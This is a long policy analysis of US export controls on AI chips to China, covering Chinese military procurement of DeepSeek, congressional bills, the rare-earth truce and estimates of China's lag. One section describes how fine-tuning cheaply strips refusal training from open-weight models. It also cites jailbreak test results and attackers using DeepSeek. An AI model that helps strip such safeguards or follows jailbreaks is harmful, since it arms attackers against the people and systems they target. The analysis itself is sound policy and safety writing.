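Chinese military procurement notices name both American chips and Chinese models. Reuters reviewed tender documents in January 2024 and found military bodies, state research institutes and universities buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. In November 2026 a commission that advises Congress on China said the Chinese military was still looking for Nvidia's best chips because Chinese ones were worse (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). The commission also thought export controls were keeping the military behind (Stan, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, 2026).

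Notices from China's military ask for particular models by name. One from 10 July 2026 sought DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" at a cyber range, a place to practise attacking and defending computer systems. An October 2024 notice sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, and one from January 2026 sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which describes these notices from the House report, says the committees did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek.

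A procurement notice shows what a buyer wanted, but not that a supplier delivered it, that the system worked or that anyone used it outside training. The notices also don't show that DeepSeek helped the military, because anyone, including an army, can download the weights once they are public.

Open release probably matters less to the Chinese military than to others, because Beijing could order a Chinese company to hand over a closed model. Chip controls can't realistically stop the military from running V4-Pro in a cyber range, because the model runs on one server. They could still stop it from running very large numbers of agents or training its own frontier model.

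The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that an American lead of a few months means almost nothing in war, because armies take years to adopt new technology. This is convincing for weapons and command systems, which need testing and training, but less so for hacking, where a new model can be useful as soon as it is available.

### Removing the safeguards

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use its model, block suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. It loses these abilities when it publishes the weights. The published model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone can undo that training by fine-tuning the model on examples of such requests paired with helpful answers. The House committees estimate that the computing for this costs a few thousand dollars, even for Zhipu's newest model.

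DeepSeek's safeguards were weak to begin with. In tests published in 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for tricking models into complying. The American models in the test responded to 8%. This difference matters for people who use the models as released, but much less for a determined attacker, who could fine-tune the safeguards out of an American open-weight model.

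Attackers already use these models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. According to public reports cited by the House committees, an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It isn't clear how much the model helped the attackers.

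The committees also cite an American AI company's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete hacking exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to make generally available. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in this area. But Mythos Preview was then about five months old, so the example shows a lag only slightly shorter than six months. Kimi K3's failure to take over Chrome in the government tests suggests that Chinese models differ a lot in this skill.

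Developers can try to leave a dangerous ability out of a model. Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking ability before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1-Pro. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skill. But it might also make the model worse at finding flaws for defenders to fix.

### How Washington has responded

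The federal government has mostly restricted its own use of Chinese models. In October 2026, orders from the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence excluded DeepSeek from federal purchases. The order for civilian agencies also covers products developed with DeepSeek's models, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

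Such bans are hard to enforce because a developer can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside another product. They can still influence companies that want government customers. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also had a commercial reason to phase them out, because by then it belonged to SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models.

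The US government's voluntary safety review apparently does not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should. CNAS (2026) opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring them, and prefers to weaken the Chinese developers.

The other response is to compete. The committees propose a national open-weight programme with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, which would amount to authorised distillation. Uren considers this the best idea in the report, because American companies will keep choosing Chinese models if they have no good alternative at home. Few researchers choose the existing American open models over Qwen. In the study of scientific papers, OpenAI's open-weight family accounted for 0.7% of the single-family papers in 2026, and Meta's Llama had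 fallen to 8.6%.

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open. The purchase makes commercial sense because Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, whichever country the model comes from. Jensen Huang told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used". American ownership could give Washington a way to press the site to remove Chinese models. Removal would make them harder to find, but it wouldn't delete existing copies or stop Chinese websites from hosting them.

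### If the controls hold and capability keeps spreading

Suppose the chip controls work as intended and Chinese developers keep publishing models about seven months behind the frontier. A hacker who needs only one server would get each new ability about seven months late. Before then, defenders could use the better American models to find and fix flaws, but only if they got early access. A Chinese company that wanted to run 100,000 agents would still lack the chips to do so. The controls would therefore limit economic and research uses that need many copies of a model more than harms that need only one.

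Free models also threaten the revenue that pays for the American lead. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to develop a model, keeps half of its revenue after the cost of running it, and can charge a premium only until a free model catches up. To recover its costs, it needs annual revenue of:

development cost ÷ (share of revenue kept × lag in years)

That is $20 billion a year with a 12-month lag, $34 billion with a seven-month lag, and $60 billion with a four-month lag.

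This is too pessimistic, because not all customers switch as soon as a free model catches up on benchmarks. Some need skills that benchmarks miss, and others pay for reliability or support. The revenue gap also suggests that closed models can keep paying customers, since Chinese companies earn far less from AI even though their models process far more of OpenRouter's tokens. In the October week, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed 41 trillion tokens there and Claude Opus 5.5 processed about 5 trillion. If DeepSeek charged a thirtieth as much per token, its model brought in about a quarter as much money as Claude Opus 5.5.

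Open-weight models put the most pressure on older and smaller American models, which do routine work that a free model can do just as well. American companies would then depend more on customers with difficult tasks. If those customers didn't pay enough, investors would probably fund fewer chips and the frontier would advance more slowly. Chinese developers would also have fewer new methods to copy and weaker models to distil. China's lag could then shrink even if its models improved no faster than before.

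American companies could protect their lead by keeping their best models to themselves for longer or showing customers less of the models' reasoning. Both would make distillation harder but would also cost them sales.

Chinese developers also have trouble making money from open-weight models, because hosting companies can sell access to the models without paying the developers unless the licence requires it. If more developers follow Alibaba and keep their best models closed, the strongest open-weight models will fall further behind the best closed ones, and American companies can charge a premium for longer.

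## What would follow if the controls tightened?

Tighter controls could lengthen China's lag by a few months, mostly by stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which the November rule already restricts. The bills before Congress in December 2026 would largely write existing policy into law and try to close the remaining routes. They could also end a trade truce under which China has held back some of its controls on rare earths, metals that American industry needs.

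### The bills before Congress

Supporters want to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Her sources are unnamed, Congress had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in mid-November that disputes over military spending and Iran could delay the defence bill.

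| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Route it targets | Stage on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Senators Jim Banks (R) and Elizabeth Warren (D); Representative Brian Mast (R) | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limit remote access | Licensed sales and renting | Reportedly cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Representatives Bill Huizenga (R) and Bill Foster (D) | Require a way to track exported AI chips | Smuggling | Reportedly cleared for the defence bill |
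| MATCH Act | Senator Pete Ricketts (R) | Extend US limits on chipmaking tools to allied companies | Chinese production | Reportedly cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Representative Michael Lawler (R) | Give BIS explicit power over remote use | Renting | Passed the House in January; the Senate has not voted |
| GAIN AI Act | Senator Jim Banks (R) | Let American buyers order chips before Chinese ones | Licensed sales | Dropped from last year's defence bill |

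Mast introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. It would give Congress 30 days to review a chip export to China and block it with a joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but the president can veto its resolutions, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes.

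The Senate version would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Chinese companies would lose very little that they can legally buy today, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to Blackwells. The ban would mainly stop Trump from reversing that policy, as he did with the H20. If he signed the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would expire in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised draft with a permanent ban, but Eastland's later account still gives "at least 18 months".

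The Senate version would still allow sales of weaker chips such as the H200. The Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break the existing rules on users or let unauthorised companies use the chips remotely. Under the January rule, the exporter certifies much of this, so the bill would make officials answerable for it.

The January rule also makes the GAIN AI Act less important. The Senate passed that bill in 2025, and Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign to remove it from the final defence bill. A few weeks later BIS adopted the act's main idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders.

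The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, quotes the US chip industry association's objection that such mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had objected similarly. That objection is harder to sustain now that Nvidia is requiring foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its tracking software. However, software that an operator can remove might satisfy the law without stopping a determined smuggler.

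Under the MATCH Act, US officials would first negotiate with allied governments about chipmaking tools. The administration would then have to apply American restrictions to foreign companies' sales. Eastland reports that an earlier version would also have stopped ASML and others from maintaining restricted machines already in China, but the current version would let them do so with US permission. The effect would depend largely on how often BIS grants permission, since lithography machines need regular maintenance and a refusal could reduce output at existing factories.

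The White House added the remote-access provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act and gave technical advice on the MATCH Act, but as of 11 November it had not endorsed either bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

If Congress leaves the bills out of the defence bill, they expire on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress takes over. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, probably with better prospects. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, supports the restrictions. Trump could still veto a separate bill, and Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Vetoing the whole defence bill would be harder. He tried it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

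The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that Republican leaders therefore have a reason to settle the terms while they still control both chambers. It also warns that laws "tend to bend" when the executive is reluctant to carry them out. From January, Democrats can respond to such reluctance with subpoenas and hearings, which may affect enforcement as much as any new law.

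### How much computing power would China lose?

ChinaTalk's estimate from spring 2026 put Chinese companies' computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The table removes one source at a time and uses a simple formula for the effect on the lag:

extra lag in years = ln(1 ÷ share remaining) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

As in the earlier lag calculation, yearly growth is fivefold if only computing power matters and fifteenfold with better methods.

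| Source removed | H100-equivalents left | Share left | Extra lag, computing power only | Extra lag, with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 2.4 million | 84% | 1 month | 1 month |
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 2.4 million | 84% | 1 month | 1 month |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.8 million | 64% | 3 months | 2 months |
| Smuggled and rented chips | 1.4 million | 48% | 5 months | 3 months |
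| All three | 0.9 million | 32% | 9 months | 5 months |

The Institute for Progress estimates different shares, with smuggling providing 22% of China's computing power and renting 24% by the end of 2026. Losing both would leave China with 54% of that computing power and again add about three to five months. The two results agree partly by luck, because both sets of estimates are rough.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Tighter controls would not remove the A800s, H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought legally, or the smuggled chips already running in Chinese data centres. Closing one route could also increase the flow through another, for example if data centres that lose their Chinese customers sell their chips to smugglers.

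Renting is the exception, because a Chinese company loses a rented chip when the lease ends. The rule already in force gives data centres until 17 February 2027 to get a licence for their existing Chinese customers, so the largest loss in the table could come in early 2027 even if Congress does nothing. A law would make the restriction easier to defend in court and harder for a later administration to drop.

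Ending smuggling would take much longer to have an effect. Suppose China's computing power, including the smuggled part, would otherwise double over the next year. If all smuggling stopped today, China would have 5.2 million H100-equivalents a year from now instead of 5.7 million. This 8% loss would add less than a month to the lag.

Even a good tracking law might not stop individual training runs. CNAS's median estimate was that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. If tracking stopped 90% of a flow that size, 14,000 chips a year would still get through. By the best estimate, Kimi K3's final training run used only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells. Tracking would do more to limit work that needs far more chips, such as serving models to customers.

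Licensed sales are hard to place in the table because most of the approved chips have not arrived. BIS approved about 760,000 more chips than Nvidia has probably sold, a difference equal to more than a quarter of China's spring total. A complete ban on H200s would keep those chips out, but the Senate bill apparently would not, because none of the provisions Banks's office lists cancels existing licences.

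The MATCH Act would take the longest to affect a Chinese developer, probably years, but it could eventually remove the most computing power. Epoch AI expects chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory to provide just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with 120,000 in 2026. That forecast relies on the memory maker CXMT more than tripling its production capacity between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, which would require many new tools. If the law kept CXMT near its 2026 capacity, China could lose more than half of the 2028 total. But Chinese factories have had years to stockpile machines, and negotiations with allies would give them more time.

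### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

The last big attempt to tighten the controls, known as the affiliates rule, lasted six weeks. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November.

BIS's 50% rule was meant to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, which could often buy goods that their parents needed a licence for. It extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company that they owned at least half of, directly or indirectly. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30% and 20% together meet the threshold. A company would not automatically be covered if a listed firm controlled it through its board but owned only 49% of it.

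This added little to the controls on AI chips, because sales to any company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence. It mattered more for chipmaking parts, software and other goods that BIS restricts mainly through the Entity List. Exporters also had to investigate who owned their customers, because no government list names all the affiliates.

China responded on 9 October by announcing export controls on five rare earths, on technology for processing them, and on some battery materials and industrial diamonds. The 17 rare earths go into the strong magnets in electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some of the controls also covered goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, just as BIS has for years controlled foreign chips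 made with American technology.

China had used minerals this way before. In December 2024, just after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have uses in semiconductors or weapons. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including two needed for high-performance magnets.

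Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a truce. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year in exchange for a suspension of China's October controls. China also suspended the gallium ban but kept the April licensing system, so it gave up only part of its leverage. The United States kept its existing restrictions on AI chips.

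Neither side reinstated its measures when the year ended. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to extend the truce to 10 January 2027. On 9 November BIS extended its suspension to that date, and China did the same for its October controls. China then extended its suspension of the gallium ban until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

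China announced that last extension on 24 November, about a week after BIS restricted renting and one day after BIS put an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. So Beijing doesn't respond to every tightening by restricting mineral exports. It may have thought the November rule was not worth losing the truce over, or it may have been waiting for January, when it can let the suspensions lapse without announcing anything new.

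Congress could force that decision. If Trump signs the bills in December, Beijing will have only a few weeks to decide how to respond before the truce expires. Chinese officials were already objecting in July, when the Senate added the bills to its version of the defence bill. Trump expects to see Xi in Miami in December, and his administration has proposed a new 20% tariff on China, so a breakdown in January would not necessarily be due to chips.

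A law would also be harder to trade away than the affiliates rule was, which is much of its appeal to supporters, who watched the administration bargain with export controls. But if China cut off rare earths in response, the president couldn't suspend the law to restore the supply unless Congress had given him the power to waive it.

### Who would bear the cost?

Allied toolmakers could lose more from the bills than Nvidia would, at least at first. Nvidia already assumes no licensed chip sales to China in its forecast, while ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would ask the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales that their companies still make, and would overrule them if they refused. China could retaliate against them as well, since its suspended rare-earth controls are not limited to exports to the United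 States.

The former congressman in Townhall compares the bills to a 1998 law that he voted for and now considers a mistake. After reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. European manufacturers then advertised satellites with no American parts, and the American industry lost customers. Congress allowed looser rules again in 2013.

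The satellite comparison works best for the Chip Security Act, which would affect buyers worldwide, some of whom might prefer a chip that doesn't report its location to an American company. It works less well for the other bills. Satellite buyers in the 1990s had capable European suppliers, while a Malaysian data centre that rejects Nvidia today would compete with Chinese companies for chips that Huawei can't make fast enough. Townhall cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from about 300,000 a year earlier, as evidence that the controls have helped the company. But at that pace Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips for the year, well short of the 1.5 million that Epoch estimated.

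Southeast Asian countries would have less room to negotiate. Malaysia can now hope that BIS will license some Chinese tenants, or that a trade deal will change the November rule. If Congress banned remote access by law, both would be less likely, and data-centre operators would have to replace their Chinese customers permanently.

### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

Some supporters want to use the controls to gain time. The Korea Times reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China would build its own chip industry whatever the United States did, and that selling it chips would only give it "a big boost" in the meantime. He also argued that slowing China down would give democratic countries room to develop powerful AI more carefully without losing their lead.

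If Chinese models are seven or eight months behind and tighter controls added three to five months, as estimated above, the American lead would be about a year. An American developer could then spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. It might have even longer, because Chinese developers copy American methods and train on American models' answers, and they would have less to copy during a pause.

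Each American AI company's closest competitors are other American companies, which the chip controls don't slow down. If one company paused development alone for six months, its American rivals would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. A longer lead over China makes it less risky for the American companies to slow down together, but it doesn't give them a reason to. Slowing down together would take regulation or an agreement between them.

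The politicians behind the bills mostly want the lead for a different purpose. Banks says the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority", and his bill would require the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". None of the provisions his office lists would make developers do more safety work. Without some other law, developers would probably use the extra months to build more capable models sooner. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

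Critics reply that the controls make the race more intense. This is plausible for chipmaking, where American restrictions have clearly added to Chinese spending. The evidence is weaker for AI models, since Chinese developers say they lack chips, not motivation. A country that is falling behind might also skip safety testing or try to steal a rival's model weights. The chip controls would not prevent either, and a theft could quickly erase the rival's lead.

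In Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute concedes that tighter controls may delay China's access to some chips, but says Washington is giving up a lot "merely to buy itself some time". Amodei also thinks the controls gain time rather than a permanent advantage. They disagree about whether that time is worth the sacrifice. The answer depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous, because a year's delay is worth much more if the most dangerous systems are two years away than if they are twenty.

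Tighter controls could help or hurt cooperation with China on AI. China's foreign ministry says that export controls disrupt supply chains and serve no one's interests, and new restrictions would hardly make Beijing more willing to discuss limits on AI. But controls also give Washington something to offer. Beijing has asked for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, and in 2025 it gave up rare-earth controls to get the affiliates rule suspended. A president could in principle offer chips in return for limits on dangerous AI development. People who support the controls for this reason have reason to be wary of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would prevent a president from offering the most valuable chips for at least 18 months.

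Any such agreement would also need a way to check how many chips each side was using and where. The tracking that the Chip Security Act requires could provide some of this information. But Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 just because it suspected that the H20 could be tracked, so it would probably not accept a system that American officials controlled.

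## What would follow if the controls loosened or collapsed?

If Chinese companies received every chip that BIS licensed between December 2025 and May 2026, China's lag would probably shrink by one or two months. If Washington allowed Blackwell sales or the controls collapsed, most of the American advantage in computing power could disappear within a few years. As of 3 December 2026 Washington was tightening the controls, but the president can reverse most of the policy without Congress, and he has done so before.

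### More H200s

Large sales of older chips would not require a new US rule, because BIS has already approved about 879,000 chips. Nvidia would have to resume shipments, and Beijing would have to let the chips in. BIS would need to raise the 50% cap only if sales went well above 879,000.

Trump still seems comfortable with these sales. In a Fox News interview from Shenzhen in November, he called the chips he had allowed "semi-obsolete" and said Nvidia "didn't even sell that many". He was right that Nvidia hadn't sold many, probably no more than 120,000. Senator Warren told the 3 December hearing that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips, according to Hendrix, but that is close to the number BIS licensed for Nvidia and AMD together.

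The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the policy differently on 13 November, saying Trump had made it "very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed but has more and faster memory, so a strict reading of his statement would rule it out, although the Commerce Department had been licensing it for months.

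### Blackwells

Trump first suggested selling China a weakened Blackwell in August 2025. "Take 30% to 50% off of it," he said, according to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage*. Nvidia's candidate was the B30A, which has one of the B300's two dies and half its computing power. The administration decided against the sale that autumn. BIS would have to change the January rule to allow it now, because half a B300 has a TPP of about 27,000, above the rule's ceiling of 21,000.

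In the Fox interview, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* points out that his term ends in January 2029, so only the two-year date falls within it. An 18-month ban passed this December would have expired by then, though a permanent one would not.

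Trump apparently wants to sell each generation once Nvidia has replaced it, and the effect of those sales depends on how long he waits. He approved the H200 about 21 months after its release. By November 2028 Blackwells will be nearly four years old, about as long as developers have recently kept using a generation of chips to train frontier models. But Trump also said in the interview that Blackwells would be obsolete "in another year", so the timetable may not be firm. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported that he said China should not get the technology of two new chips due "fairly soon". Those chips would also make Blackwell look older.

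### How could the controls collapse?

Trump could trade the controls away. He met Xi Jinping three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings led to a joint Board of Trade, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

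In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. So there is no public sign that Trump offered Xi any chips.

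The meeting may have delayed new restrictions, though. CNA cites American press reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. Three days before he saw Xi, Trump was asked about his divided cabinet and said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

Beijing has reason to keep negotiating with Trump. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls him "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. But his party lost both chambers of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump is now less able to deliver what he promises. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

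A deal to loosen controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Beijing has already sought, would probably matter more than a deal on finished chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough memory, Huawei could in theory have made up to about 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than four times what BIS licensed.

Any such trade would also be lopsided. China can stop exporting rare earths again whenever it likes, while the United States could refuse to sell more chips but could not take back those it had delivered.

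A court is less likely to bring down the whole system. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedure for suing federal agencies, and BIS clearly has the power to restrict exports of goods. The rule on renting computing power is more vulnerable, because it is uncertain whether Congress gave BIS power over computing services. If a court struck that rule down, Chinese companies could go back to renting freely. ChinaTalk estimated in the spring that renting supplied over a third of their computing power. A ruling against the 25% tariff on H200s would not make any new sales legal.

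The controls could also fail because nobody enforces them, and there was some evidence of this in 2026. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler resisted it. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the curbs "will start a trade war with China" and, after Trump had decided, offered to "develop some options and come back".

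That account rests on six unnamed sources, some of whom may oppose Lutnick, and a Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted him. But Bessent has made part of the complaint publicly, saying that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen".

Lutnick's opponents prevailed in that dispute. Within two weeks of the Axios story, BIS had published its rule on renting and put Megaspeed on the Entity List. But Commerce still decides licence applications with the other agencies, and The Business Times notes that the White House has publicly backed Lutnick. If Commerce disliked the new rule, it could approve applications generously under case-by-case review without changing the rule.

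### What the studies predict

The most detailed study of H200 sales is Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published just before Trump announced his decision. It compares how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. The last two rows of the table come from the institute's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*

| Policy | American advantage in computing power made in 2026 |
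|---|---|
| No exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, if developers calculate with 8-bit numbers | 1.3 to 4.0 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, if American developers use 4-bit numbers | 2.1 to 6.7 times |
| B30A sales, cautious scenario | just under 4 times |
| Sales of B30As and similar chips from all American companies, most aggressive scenario | China ahead by 1.1 times |

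The H200 study has nine scenarios, which differ in Chinese demand and in whether chipmakers would divert production from American orders. It assumes that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on B30As, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies, and would also smuggle some Blackwells.

The results depend on the number format because Blackwells can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hoppers can't. A B300 calculates three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Hoppers can store a model's parameters at 4 bits to save memory, but they still calculate at 8. When the study appeared, the institute knew of no frontier developer that trained its models with Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic.

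At 8 bits, the institute estimates that an H200 training cluster costs around 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. Its own figures show why. Matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which are cheaper but all need cables, switches and electricity:

| Part of the cost | B300 cluster | H200 cluster with the same 8-bit performance |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $71 | $87 |
| Network | $19 | $43 |
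| Electricity | $10 | $15 |
| Total | $100 | $145 |

A B30A cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster. For the same budget, B30As would therefore provide about a quarter more computing power than H200s at 8 bits, but roughly four times as much at 4 bits. If 4-bit training becomes common, the difference between selling China Hopper chips like the H200 and Blackwell chips like the B30A will be much larger than it was in 2025.

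The institute probably understates Blackwell's advantage over the H200 at running models. Nvidia advertises a Blackwell system as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The institute divides this by 2 for the 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 for the H200's smaller network and by 2.5 for the H200's lower price, which leaves an advantage of 1.7 times per dollar. But the 3.5 assumes that Chinese engineers could link many more H200s than Nvidia's current products allow. If they could not, experts the institute consulted put Blackwell's advantage per dollar at 2.5 to 5 times for large mixture-of-experts models, the kind most leading Chinese developers make.

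The ratios in the first table also look more dramatic than they are. They cover only one year's new chips, while the American advantage in all existing chips is about five to seven times. The "no smuggling" baseline has never existed. If China ended up with more new computing power than the United States while paying 20% more for it, Chinese companies would have to outspend American ones, which is hard to believe when they earn about a tenth as much from AI.

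The prediction about demand has a mixed record. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the institute expected China to buy more than 2 million chips in a year without export restrictions. Chinese customers asked for 3.4 million in six months, so there was real demand. But the H200 study noted that Beijing had not restricted chips as good as the H200 and predicted that Chinese companies would buy them in large numbers. Beijing began limiting purchases that same month.

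### What would 879,000 chips add?

If China had received all 879,000 licensed chips, and each equaled one H100, the computing power available to Chinese companies would have risen by 31%, from the 2.8 million H100-equivalents ChinaTalk estimated for spring 2026 to about 3.7 million. The added chips would about equal Huawei's 2026 production, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

The formula used for tighter controls also works in reverse, with China's total growing instead of shrinking:

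| Chips delivered | Share of China's spring 2026 total | Reduction in lag, computing power only | Reduction in lag, with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000, the most Nvidia has probably sold | 4% | 0.3 months | 0.2 months |
| 879,000, licensed | 31% | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 million, the institute's estimate of demand | 71% | 4.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.4 million, requested | 121% | 5.9 months | 3.5 months |

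If Huawei's 2026 output is added to the total first, the licensed chips raise that total by 24% and the reduction falls to between 0.9 and 1.6 months. If only new chips count, because old ones are too weak for the largest training runs, adding the licensed chips to Huawei's annual output doubles the supply and the reduction is three to five months.

This conversion is weak for several reasons. ChinaTalk's total could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million, which alone could change the two-month figure to anywhere from about one month to three. The formula also treats a country's chips as one machine, while BIS divided its approvals among many buyers. Some of the chips would replace rented ones, since a company with H200s in Shanghai might stop renting in Malaysia. And RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training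 run. Extra chips might therefore support more users and more experiments long before they shortened the lag.

The ratio of computing power avoids some of these problems. The United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the spring, or 5.1 times China's total. The licensed chips would cut that ratio by about a quarter, to 3.9. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the AI safety rules proposed by advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%.

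### The case for selling

Jensen Huang's best argument against the controls is that they gain the US a few years but create a permanent rival in Huawei. Chinese developers have built their software around Nvidia's chips, and moving it is slow and expensive. While they stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer demanding customers to find faults in its chips and pay for the next one. If they have to leave, Huawei gets a protected market in which to grow until it can compete with Nvidia in other countries. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", Huang told investors in 2025, according to The Korea Times.

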